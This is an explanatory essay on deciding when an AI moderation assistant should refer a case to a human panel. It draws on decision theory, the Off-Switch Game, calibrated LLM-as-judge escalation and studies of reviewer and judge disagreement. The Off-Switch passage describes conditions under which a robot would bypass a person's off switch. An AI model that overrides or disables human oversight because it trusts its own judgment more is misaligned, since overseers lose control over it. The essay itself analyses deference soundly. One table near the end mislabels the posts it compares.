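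Stakes also affect what the assistant does with the cases it decides itself. Suppose panels were so scarce that using one counted as a loss of 0.75. A post with a 30% chance of removal has an expected loss of 1.2 if the assistant leaves it up and 0.7 if it removes it. The assistant should then remove the post without asking a panel, even though the panel would probably have left it up.

The convening cost can also vary by case. A community could set it higher for an urgent post, because the post goes on doing harm while eleven people find time to meet.

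The left side of the rule is what decision theory calls the expected value of perfect information, the most a decision-maker should pay to learn the verdict before acting. Convening a panel makes sense when that value exceeds the panel's cost.

### A robot with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same idea to study why a machine might let a person turn it off. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

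A rational person permits the action exactly when U is positive. The robot therefore never does worse by waiting than by choosing for itself, and it does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Waiting gains 2, so the robot should wait even though it is 90% sure the person will say yes.

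The formula for Δ is the left-hand side of the stakes-weighted rule. The first term in the braces is the robot's expected loss from switching itself off when the person wanted the action, and the second is its expected loss from acting when the person didn't. The game has no penalty for asking. If there were a penalty of c, the robot should wait only when Δ exceeded c.

This changes if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a large red off switch. In the numerical example, suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever is at stake. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. Once e exceeds about 18%, waiting is worth less than the 7 the robot gets by ignoring the person and acting.

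They also solved a more realistic version, in which the person errs less often when more is at stake and the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the person permits an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that chance rises with U. C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track what is good for them. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the overrides happened at random. For the toddler, the second term is larger, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's choices carry little information.

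Later work supports the same trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person communicate a preference first. In this version, the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person is imperfectly rational, it leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

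Programming the robot to be less sure of itself can make it more deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants produces less value for the person, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

In the game, U is fixed before anyone touches the switch. The person's choice is evidence about U, so it can be wrong, and a confident robot can have a reason to bypass it. A constitutive verdict can't be wrong in this way because it is itself the standard. The panel therefore fills the role of the perfectly rational person, whatever its members are like. If an assistant considers the panel foolish, that opinion doesn't enter the loss. The assistant can justify deciding a post itself only by showing that it can predict the verdict well enough, given what a panel costs.

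### Testing the rule on human majorities

Researchers have built and tested systems much like this, mostly to grade the output of language models. Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers to a question, because human raters are slow and expensive. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out when to rely on such a judge. They scored it on whether it agreed with people, and where several people had rated the same pair, they counted the majority's choice as correct.

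The user of their system doesn't set a price for human judgement. Instead, the user chooses how much disagreement to tolerate among the cases the judge keeps, for example 10%. The system then looks for the lowest confidence at which the judge can be trusted:

1. Collect human choices on 500 calibration cases, along with the judge's choice and its confidence on each.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
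3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, cautious enough to be too low at most 10% of the time.
4. Lower the threshold in steps, and stop at the last one for which the bound is still within the tolerated rate.

Suppose 200 calibration cases lie above some threshold, and the user tolerates 10% disagreement. With a single judge, the threshold passes if the judge disagreed with people on 14 or fewer of them and fails if it disagreed on 15 or more. Fifteen out of 200 is only 7.5%, but a judge with a true disagreement rate just over 10% could easily do that well by luck.

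Jung and colleagues obtained the confidence score by simulating a small vote. They showed the model a few past choices by one human rater and asked it to predict that rater's next choice, did the same for up to five raters, and averaged the predictions. On the TL;DR set of summaries, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from about 20 percentage points to 4. To save money, they also arranged judges in a chain. A cheap model goes first, and a stronger one takes over if the first isn't confident enough. If the last model isn't confident enough either, the system gives no answer, and an assistant would send the case to a panel.

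They repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of each dataset into calibration and test cases. On TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, the system answered 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of the runs. On ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the target was 85%. The system answered 63.2% of the cases and met the target in 91.0% of the runs. When GPT-4 answered every case, it never met either target.

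An assistant can meet a target for average disagreement and still make bad decisions. If it decides 900 posts itself with a 5% verdict-prediction error and another 100 with a 50% error, its average error is 9.5%, within a 10% limit. A community with a convening cost of 0.05 would want panels for those 100 posts. To follow the cost-based rule, it would have to check the error near the threshold as well as the average above it.

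### How well the guarantees have held up

The method assumes that a more confident judge agrees with people more often. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this assumption often fails. They kept the 500 calibration cases and the 85% target but used different judges, most of them newer, and four datasets. The original method should have met the target in at least 90% of runs. Depending on the dataset, it met the target in 46.9% to 90.8% of runs with one chain of judges and in 37.0% to 74.0% with another. They then trained a separate network to produce the confidence score, using about 3,000 further examples for each dataset. This raised the success rate for all eight combinations of judge chain and dataset, but only two reached 90%.

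Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, ask the judge each question twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and average the results. This lowers the measured confidence of a judge that favours whichever answer comes first. They also use a more lenient test than Jung and colleagues. With 200 calibration cases above the threshold and a 10% limit, it allows 19 disagreements instead of 14. Its guarantee is weaker, because it keeps disagreement within the limit on average over many calibration sets, but not necessarily for a particular user's set. Calibrated with 1,000 human labels, the system accepted between 43.0% and 58.3% of judgements on ChatArena, depending on the model, with disagreement just under 10%.

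Both methods deal with two options, but a panel might choose among removing a post, adding a warning, restricting who can see it and leaving it alone. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that the link between confidence and agreement breaks down as the number of options grows. It proposes drawing up a shortlist that very probably contains the human choice, then either picking from it or abstaining.

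Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues against using a single measure of uncertainty to decide what to escalate. A judge may be uncertain because it can't predict how people would answer, or because it predicts that they would disagree. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and sent a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Choosing pairs by the first kind of uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether the more elaborate method is worth using. The judge, a 2026 OpenAI model, reported an average confidence above 90 out of 100, and its confidence did not predict its errors.

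Lail advises escalating the cases the judge is ignorant about and leaving the contested ones. That would often be bad advice for the community's panel, because the community needs one decision. Lail scores the judge on how well it predicts the spread of people's answers, so a judge that correctly predicts an even split can't improve its score. But if the assistant correctly predicts that members are evenly split on a post and can't predict the panel's verdict better than chance, its verdict-prediction error is 50%, and the rule convenes a panel at any cost below 0.5.

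### Five hundred verdicts

The human majorities in these tests are a poor substitute for a legitimate procedure. ChatArena has only one human choice for each pair of answers, so agreement with people there means agreement with one person. Jung and colleagues collected three to five opinions on 600 of the pairs for a separate analysis. They hired 21 online workers who had university degrees and had passed a test on examples the researchers had written. The workers could judge answers competently, but nobody had given them authority to settle anything, and they voted without hearing each other's reasons. The threshold test would work the same way if a panel's verdicts replaced the workers' choices. The coverage figures would not carry over, because a panel that deliberates may be easier or harder to predict than workers answering alone.

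Real verdicts also take far more work to collect. Five hundred panels of eleven people take 5,500 votes, and at a loss of 0.05 per panel, convening them adds as much loss as 25 wrong decisions. But the panels also decide the 500 posts. If those posts are a fair sample of the year's 1,000 reports, the rule would have handled them for a loss of 11. Calibration therefore adds a net loss of 14, compared with the rule's total of 22 for the whole year.

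Fewer verdicts would be enough if the assistant almost never disagreed with the panel. Under Jung and colleagues' test with a single judge, 22 kept cases with no disagreements support a 10% limit, and 45 support a 5% limit. Every disagreement raises the number required. The cases the assistant isn't confident about need verdicts too, because nobody knows in advance where the threshold will fall.

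A court that issues 70 rulings a year would take about seven years to produce 500 verdicts. The guarantees assume that later cases resemble the calibration cases and that people would judge them the same way. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from these assumptions by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but only the chatbots changed in that test. Over seven years, a court's membership and its reading of the law may change as well.

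## Which verdict counts if the procedure might decide differently next time?

Panel verdicts vary when people run the same procedure again on the same case. Eleven other members might have voted the other way, and so might the same eleven on another day. This variation, called verdict noise, complicates using the panel's verdict as the label, which would be straightforward if every properly chosen panel returned the same one.

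To measure how often a procedure would decide differently, somebody has to put the same cases through it twice without telling either group what the other decided. Courts rarely do this, but a scientific conference has done it with about a thousand papers.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS is a large annual machine-learning conference. Several reviewers score and discuss each submitted paper, and an area chair then recommends accepting or rejecting it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports an experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran as programme chairs in 2014. They sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Both committees reached decisions on 166 of these papers and disagreed about 43 (25.9%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

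In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random 10% of submissions (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between two copies of the paper. The committees didn't know a second copy existed. They disagreed about 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

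The committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. If both had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed about 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but their rate was closer to chance than to zero. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time.

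Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair preferred the other committee's decision. But on 24 papers the two committees were each unanimous and still reached opposite decisions, so even a unanimous verdict might be different with another committee.

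The 23.0% figure is probably too low for papers that reached a decision, because it includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews and counts each as an agreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets 26.6%. A smaller problem pushes the figure up. For 50 papers, the authors responded only to the reviews of the higher-scoring copy, so the two committees didn't always see the same defence.

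Larger committees are less noisy. Huang used public review scores to simulate pairs of committees at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. For 2025, committees of two reviewers disagreed on 30.3% of papers, and committees of four disagreed on 24.2%. The true rates may be higher, because the same method underestimated disagreement at NeurIPS. Adjusted to that conference's acceptance rate, it predicted 21.9% with four reviewers, while the 2021 experiment found 26.6%.

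### The same claim before another judge

Asylum decisions seem to vary at least as much, although the studies cover single judges, not panels. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman examined 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. The court assigned cases to judges largely at random, yet one judge decided for the applicant in 89% of cases and another in 2%.

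No two judges decided the same claim, so Fischman could not count disagreements directly. But the judges' grant rates limit how often they could disagree. If one judge would grant 89% of a set of claims and another 2%, they must disagree about at least 87% of them. Averaging such limits over all pairs of judges, Fischman estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about between 28.8% and 51.7% of claims. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) shows that the differences persist, with judges' denial rates in the San Francisco court ranging from 1.3% to 91.6% over six years.

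Judges with the same approval rate can also approve different people. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canadian refugee appeals, in which one judge decides whether an appeal deserves a full hearing and, if it does, a second judge hears it. He used the second decision to check the first. Judges with equal approval rates disagreed about 13% of all claimants, and another judge with the same approval rate would have rejected 58% of the claimants the average judge approved.

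*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) cites an estimate that at least 40% of civil cases in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit could be decided differently depending on which three judges hear them. This is the share of cases on which at least two possible panels would disagree. Two randomly chosen panels would disagree less often, so the 40% is not comparable with the 23% at NeurIPS.

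### What should the assistant try to match?

Suppose 80% of the panels the online community could convene would remove a post, and the community's AI assistant knows this. An evaluator could score the assistant's decision against the verdict of one actual panel, the modal verdict (the most common one across possible panels), or the full distribution of verdicts, which is 80% for removal and 20% against.

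If the standard is the actual verdict, an assistant that removes the post has a 20% chance of contradicting it. The rule for verdicts that are right by definition applies unchanged. If convening a panel counts as a loss of 0.05, the assistant should convene one, because 0.20 is more than 0.05. No panel sits on a post that the assistant decides itself, so the 20% is an average over the panels that might have sat.

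If the standard is the modal verdict, removing the post is correct and the assistant's error is zero. A panel that leaves the post up is now wrong, which happens 20% of the time. Convening a panel therefore has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, and the assistant should decide the post itself. More generally, let u be the chance that the assistant is mistaken about the modal verdict, e the chance that a single panel departs from it, and c the convening cost. Then:

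defer when u > c + e

This repeats the hospital's comparison, with an error rate for the expert. It treats the panel's verdict as evidence of what most panels would decide rather than as the standard.

The two standards can lead to opposite decisions in the closest cases. Suppose 55% of panels would decide a post one way and 45% the other, and the assistant has a 30% chance of being wrong about which verdict is more common. If the standard is the verdict an actual panel would reach, the assistant has a 48% chance of missing it and should convene a panel. If the standard is the modal verdict, the assistant should decide alone, because its expected loss is 0.30 and a panel's is 0.50 (0.05 for convening it plus 0.45 for the chance that it reaches the less common verdict).

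Copus found the same conflict in deciding which appeals need a judge's attention and which can go to staff attorneys, who draft decisions for the court. Suppose 10% of panels would reverse a lower court's ruling and the rest would uphold it. If each panel's own view is the standard, judges should handle the case themselves whenever a panel that would reverse is sitting, but if the standard is the court's collective view, staff attorneys can handle it whichever panel sits. Copus prefers the collective view and defines a ruling's degree of error as the share of all possible panels that would reverse it after careful study.

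If the assistant can forecast the distribution of a panel's verdicts, it can work out which verdict is most likely and the chance that an actual verdict will differ. This is more useful than trying to imitate the distribution, which no single decision can match. The assistant could remove such posts by lottery, with an 80% chance of removal, and authors would face the same odds as with a panel, but the lottery would skip the members' deliberation.

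### Beating a second panel

In the example, the assistant's answer differs from a new panel verdict 20% of the time, while two panel verdicts differ from each other 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The assistant's lower rate is not enough to conclude that it does the panel's job better than a panel does.

The gap follows from arithmetic. If a panel returns the less common verdict with probability m, an assistant that always gives the more common one misses with probability m. Two panels differ when exactly one of them returns the less common verdict, which happens with probability 2m(1 − m). This is larger than m whenever m is between 0 and one half.

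Even a useless program can pass this test. At NeurIPS in 2021, a program that rejected every paper unread would have differed from a committee on 22.7% of papers, slightly less than the 23.0% on which the committees differed from each other. Another version of *Judicial Errors* puts disagreement between Canadian judges at 17% of appeals at least, and the judges approved only 14%. A program that refused every appeal would therefore agree with a judge more often than a second judge would.

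The 32% is also not the panel's error rate. If the actual verdict is the standard, the panel that decides a post cannot be wrong about it, while the assistant has a 20% chance of being wrong. The assistant is more accurate than a panel only under the modal standard, and only because it has learned what panels usually decide.

Consistency isn't good evidence either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagreed with each other less than human committees do. That makes the model committees more predictable, but it doesn't show that they choose the papers a legitimate committee would.

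### How low can the miss rate go?

If committees can reach different decisions on the same paper, even the best possible forecaster will sometimes be wrong. The 2021 result implies a limit on how well anyone could predict a new NeurIPS committee's decision.

For a paper whose less common verdict has probability m, the best guess misses with probability m and two committees disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). As m rises towards one half, disagreement rises more and more slowly. For a given average disagreement, the average of m is therefore lowest when m is the same for every paper. Setting the disagreement rate to 0.23 gives

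2m(1 − m) = 0.23, so m = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.23)) / 2 ≈ 0.133

No predictor could miss a fresh committee's decision less than about 13% of the time. The calculation assumes that:

- both committees had the same chance of accepting any given paper;
- they decided independently of each other;
- the predictor doesn't know who will sit on the fresh committee;
- the fresh committee's papers resemble those in the experiment.

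The third assumption matters a great deal in some courts. Someone who knew which San Francisco judge would hear an asylum claim could predict the outcome far better than someone who knew only the claim.

The 13% limit is also an estimate. Huang gives a 95% confidence interval of 20.2% to 25.8% for the disagreement rate, which puts the limit between 11% and 15%. Excluding the withdrawn papers raises the limit to about 16%.

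The same formula corrects a common benchmark. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tests a model that compares papers. Because 100% accuracy is unrealistic, its reference is the rate at which two reviewers agree on how to rank two papers, which was 61.0% across 46 conferences. But under the same assumptions, that rate of agreement means a predictor could in principle be right about 73% of the time. A model that scores 65% does better than a second reviewer but is still well short of the best possible forecast.

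The 13% limit is an average, and the right deferral rule depends on how the noise is spread across papers. If every NeurIPS paper had a 13% chance of the less common verdict, an AI with a convening cost of 0.05 should send all of them to a committee. If instead 46% of papers had an even chance of acceptance and the other 54% were certain to be rejected, an AI that could tell them apart should reject the 54% itself, even though it would miss about 23% of verdicts on average if it decided every paper. Either pattern would produce roughly the counts that Beygelzimer and colleagues observed. To distinguish them, the conference would have to send some papers to three or more committees.

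### Grading a forecast

Counting misses is a poor way to grade an assistant that forecasts the distribution of verdicts. If panels would remove a post 80% of the time, forecasts of 60%, 80% and 100% would all miss equally often, because removal is the likelier verdict under each. A proper scoring rule gives the 80% forecast the best expected score because it matches the true probability.

The Brier score is the simplest example. Let f be the forecast chance of removal, and let v be 1 if a panel removes the post and 0 if it leaves it up. The score is (f − v)², and lower is better. If the true chance of removal is q, the expected score is

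q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only if the forecast equals q. The second comes from verdict noise, and no forecaster can reduce it. With q at 0.8, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while forecasts of 60% and 100% both have 0.20.

Small changes to the scoring rule can spoil it. If the score were the gap between f and v, without the square, the forecast of 80% would score 0.32 on average and the forecast of 100% would score 0.20, so the assistant would do best by claiming certainty it didn't have. The logarithmic loss that developers commonly use to train classifiers is proper, so a model trained on one verdict per case can still learn the odds, given enough similar cases.

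Two panels disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the noise term, so the lowest possible average Brier score is exactly half the disagreement rate, however the noise is spread across papers. For NeurIPS in 2021, that minimum is 0.115. Forecasting a 22.7% chance of acceptance for every paper would score about 0.176, so a useful forecaster has to score between the two. One that scored 0.135 would be 0.02 above the minimum, so its forecasts would typically differ from the true probabilities by about 14 percentage points.

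A community could do the same for its own panels. One verdict per post is enough to grade the forecasts. Sending a random sample of posts to two panels would also show how much of the remaining error is noise.

### Finality or equal treatment

The best reason to use the actual verdict is that it came from a panel the community authorised to decide, while the modal panel is hypothetical. Using the actual verdict also lets disputes end. If an estimate of what most panels would say could overturn a verdict, the losing side could reopen any case by disputing the estimate. Fischman quotes Justice Brandeis's view that settling a rule of law may matter more than settling it correctly.

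Counting the modal verdict is a better way to treat like cases alike. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette*, quote Robert Jackson, a former US attorney general, who told Congress in 1940 that it was "repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on which judge happened to hear the case. Copus adds that an appeal court's judges are collectively more likely to be right than any three of them, and that their shared view has more democratic authority than one panel's. When the verdict is itself the standard, the argument from equal treatment still helps, but the argument from accuracy doesn't, because it needs an independent right answer.

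Keeping the whole distribution of verdicts protects papers that only a minority of committees would accept. Cortes and Lawrence argue that inconsistent errors may be better than consistent ones, which could shut out the same kind of paper every time. If 30% of committees would accept a certain kind of paper, a conference that always followed the most common verdict would never publish one. With real committees, an author who submitted such a paper to three conferences would have about a 66% chance of at least one acceptance.

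Finality and equal treatment can conflict when similar posts go to different panels. If each panel has an 80% chance of removing such a post, there is a 32% chance that one of two posts stays up and the other comes down. Letting both verdicts stand treats the authors unequally, but removing both posts, as most panels would, means overruling the panel that kept one up. Courts often treat the first verdict as precedent for later cases. That achieves both aims, but with a 20% risk that every later author gets the verdict most panels would have rejected.

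When a panel's verdict is itself the standard, the verdict it actually gives has to count, even if the panel might decide differently next time. Otherwise, the panel was never the authority. For posts that no panel sees, the assistant should choose the verdict a panel would most likely give, which minimizes the expected mismatch and treats similar posts alike. Deciding whether to convene a panel at all is harder, because each panel reintroduces some of the random variation in verdicts.

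A community could assign a weight, λ, to how bad it is for an author to receive a verdict that most panels would not have given, relative to a wrong decision by the assistant. If the assistant knows the odds, deciding alone has an expected loss of e and convening a panel has an expected loss of c + λe, so it should defer when (1 − λ)e > c. For the post that 80% of panels would remove, e is 0.2, so with c at 0.05 the assistant should convene a panel only if λ is below 0.75.

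## Can predicted disagreement stand in for expected error?

An assistant has to learn from verdicts to estimate its verdict-prediction error, but verdicts are much harder to collect than single opinions. A community might therefore prefer a simpler rule, under which the assistant convenes a panel whenever it predicts that people will disagree about a post, since a panel seems hardest to predict when its members are divided. But disagreement among people is not the same as uncertainty about the verdict, because people can disagree a lot about a post whose verdict is almost certain.

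### From opinions to a verdict

Let t be the share of the community's members who would vote to remove a post. Contestedness is the chance that two randomly chosen members disagree about it. Either of the two could be the one who favours removal, so

contestedness = 2t(1 − t)

This is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when members are evenly split.

Now suppose n randomly chosen members vote independently. The chance that they remove the post is

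q(t) = Σ C(n, k) · tᵏ · (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k large enough for removal

For the panel of eleven under simple majority, k runs from 6 to 11. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, except that t is the share of members who favour removal rather than the chance that a voter is right.

The assistant can't observe t. It has a belief about t, which is a probability for each value t might take, based on whatever it has learned from similar posts. Its forecast that the panel will remove the post is the average of q(t) over that belief, written E[q(t)]. Hence:

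verdict-prediction error = min( E[q(t)], 1 − E[q(t)] )

Contestedness depends only on t, but the error also depends on the panel's size, the voting rule and how much the assistant knows about t.

### A divided public and a predictable verdict

Suppose a member reports a sarcastic joke. The community has seen so many like it that the assistant knows t is 0.55. The joke's contestedness is 0.495, almost the maximum.

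If the community put the joke to a vote of 1,001 randomly chosen members, about 551 would vote for removal, with a standard deviation of about 16. The joke would stay up only if 500 or fewer voted for removal, which happens about 0.08% of the time. A rule that sends the most contested cases to a vote first would put the joke near the front of the queue, even though the assistant can already predict the result with near certainty.

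The usual panel of eleven is much less predictable. It would remove the joke 63.3% of the time, so the assistant's error is 36.7%. With the joke just as contested, the error would be 45% with one voter and about 16% with 101.

The assistant also needs a precise estimate of t to be nearly certain of the large vote's outcome. If its estimate of 0.55 is typically off by five percentage points, its chance of error in the vote of 1,001 rises from 0.08% to about 17%, because t could easily be below one half.

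Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show how a confidence score can be right about individuals and wrong about a majority, or the reverse. They created artificial data in which 70% of annotators would give one label to a certain group of points and 30% would give another, so the majority label for that group never changes. A standard method for correcting a classifier's confidence reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25% to 1.11% when they measured accuracy against majority labels. The same method increased the gap from 6.26% to 9.64% when they measured accuracy against the label of one random annotator.

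Tao and colleagues regard a random annotator's label as the proper target. An assistant that answers to a panel should instead predict the panel's majority verdict. If 70% of potential panel members favour removing a post, the assistant should be 70% confident that one member chosen at random will vote to remove it, 92% confident that a majority of a random panel of eleven will, and practically certain that a majority of 1,001 will.

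### A united public and an unpredictable verdict

Another reported post contains a slang word that the assistant has never seen. All the members know the word, but the assistant can tell from context only that it is either a vicious insult or a harmless nickname. The assistant therefore assigns equal probability to t being 0.95 or 0.05.

Contestedness is 0.095 in both cases, so the assistant can be sure that members largely agree, but it doesn't know what they agree on. A panel of eleven would almost certainly follow the majority of members, yet the assistant's guess at the verdict is no better than chance. Making the panel larger would not improve that guess.

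A rule based on contestedness therefore wrongly ranks the joke far above the slang post, even though the assistant's error is higher for the slang post whether 11 or 1,001 people vote.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, describe a way to separate the error that would remain even if the assistant knew t exactly from the error caused by not knowing t. For a rule that counts mistakes, the first kind of error is the average of min(q(t), 1 − q(t)) over the assistant's belief about t. With a panel of eleven, it accounts for all of the 36.7% error on the joke and almost none of the 50% error on the slang post.

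Like Chow's rule, the method of Hofman and colleagues declines the cases with the highest total expected loss, measured with the same loss used to evaluate the system. With two possible answers, contestedness is the part of a squared-error loss that remains when t is known. Ranking posts by expected contestedness therefore ignores the loss that comes from not knowing t, and Hofman and colleagues warn that using one part alone can be misleading. In their test on forest-cover data, matching the measure of uncertainty to the loss gave the best order, and the choice of measure mattered most when the loss was a count of mistakes.

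### Rules that need more than a simple majority

Contestedness treats t and 1 − t alike, as does a simple majority, but many procedures don't. Suppose the community removes a post only if two-thirds of the panel vote for removal, which takes eight of the eleven votes. The assistant knows t exactly in each row of this table.

| Share who favour removal | Contestedness | Error under simple majority | Error under the two-thirds rule |
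|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.44 | 12% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 11% |
| 67% | 0.44 | 12% | 48% |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1% | 16% |

When members are evenly split, the post will probably stay up, because eight votes for removal are unlikely. The verdict is hardest to predict when about 68% of members favour removal, close to the two-thirds the rule requires. Posts that 33% and 67% of members would remove divide members equally, yet the assistant's error is about 1% for the first and 48% for the second. Even a post that four-fifths of members would remove is harder to predict than an evenly split one.

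A stricter rule moves the peak further. If removal required all eleven votes, the post with the least predictable verdict would be one that 94% of members wanted to remove, with a contestedness of only 0.11. Under that rule, an assistant that convened panels for posts that divide members evenly would be convening them for posts with a 1 in 2,048 chance of removal.

When there are more than two options, a more contested decision can also have a more predictable result. Contestedness is then 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. If 40% of members want to remove a post and the rest divide equally between adding a warning, restricting who can see it and leaving it alone, contestedness is 0.72. In a large vote where the most popular option wins, removal is practically certain. If members instead divide equally between removing the post and leaving it alone, contestedness is only 0.50, but the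 two options are equally likely to win.

### What a good disagreement predictor leaves out

Researchers who study disagreement usually want to predict it for its own sake. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), for example, separately measures how well language models predict the majority label and the variance of annotators' votes, t(1 − t), which is half the contestedness.

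*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to find patients about whom doctors would disagree. One trains a classifier to predict the distribution of doctors' diagnoses and then calculates disagreement from its output. The other trains a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly.

In their set-up, doctors see everything relevant about a patient, including the medical history, while the model gets only part of it, such as an image. Patients with the same model input can therefore have different values of t. Raghu and colleagues proved that the direct method is unbiased, so its predictions match the true disagreement on average. The classifier method overestimates disagreement whenever the information the model lacks affects the diagnosis.

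An ideal direct predictor gives the average disagreement among patients who look the same to the model, so its predictions average to the overall disagreement across all patients. The classifier method averages the doctors' opinions before calculating disagreement. Disagreement is a concave function of t (its graph curves downwards), so its value at an average t is at least as large as the average of its values.

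The size of the overestimate is the sum, over the possible answers, of the variance in the share of experts who would give that answer. With two answers, one can check this directly. Write μ for E[t], the average value of t in the assistant's belief. The classifier method gives 2μ(1 − μ), and the direct method gives E[2t(1 − t)]. The difference is

2μ(1 − μ) − E[2t(1 − t)] = 2(E[t²] − μ²) = 2 Var(t)

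which is twice the variance of the assistant's belief about t. One Var(t) comes from the share who favour removal, and an equal one comes from the share who favour leaving the post up.

For the slang post, μ is 0.5, so the classifier method gives 0.5 instead of the true 0.095. The gap of 0.405 is twice the variance of t (0.2025). For the joke, t is known, so the variance is zero and both methods give 0.495.

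Raghu and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an example much like the slang post. Each case is a number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and 1, and the task is to say which curve it came from. The experts get the number, but the model gets only its size, without the sign. At a size of 1.5, the experts favour one curve by about 95% to 5%, and the sign determines which one. The model can calculate exactly how much the experts disagree, but not which curve they favour.

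The variance term gets in the way when the goal is to find patients who need a second opinion, and predicting disagreement directly also did better in Raghu and colleagues' medical tests. But an assistant that predicts verdicts needs to know when it can't tell which way people lean. A disagreement predictor leaves that uncertainty out of its score, and a better one leaves out more of it.

The theorem still gives a good reason to predict the quantity one actually needs. A model trained on one panel verdict per post, with a proper scoring rule, learns E[q(t)] without estimating t. It should then calculate its error from that forecast. If the assistant instead learned to predict how often two panels would disagree about a post, it would repeat the mistake, because two panels would almost always agree about the slang post too.

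### How much disagreement matters to a panel

It is possible to say how much of a panel's unpredictability comes from contestedness. Consider the share of the panel's n members who will vote for removal. From the assistant's point of view, its variance is

V = Var(t) + E[2t(1 − t)] / 2n

The first term comes from not knowing t, and the second from not knowing which members will be on the panel. A larger panel is a better sample of the community, so the second term shrinks as n grows, while the first stays the same.

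When a single random member decides, V is exactly half the score from Raghu and colleagues' classifier method, so that score ranks posts correctly. With eleven members, contestedness counts for one eleventh as much as it does with one, and with 1,001 it hardly counts. For the slang post, Var(t) is 0.2025, and contestedness adds only 0.0043 with a panel of eleven.

For simple majority, the error depends mainly on how far μ is from one half, measured in units of √V. If the vote share is roughly normal, the error is the chance that a normal variable falls more than |μ − ½| / √V standard deviations below its mean. For the joke and a panel of eleven, this distance is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third of a standard deviation, which gives an error of 37%.

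Two more posts help to separate the effects. The assistant knows that 70% of members would vote to remove a post that mocks someone's accent. For a post in an unfamiliar dialect, it thinks there is a 70% chance that every member would vote for removal and a 30% chance that nobody would. The average of t, the share of members who would vote for removal, is 0.7 for both posts.

| Post | Expected contestedness | Score from the classifier method | Error, 11 voters | Error, 1,001 voters |
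|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.495 | 0.495 | 37% | 0.08% |
| Slang | 0.095 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% |
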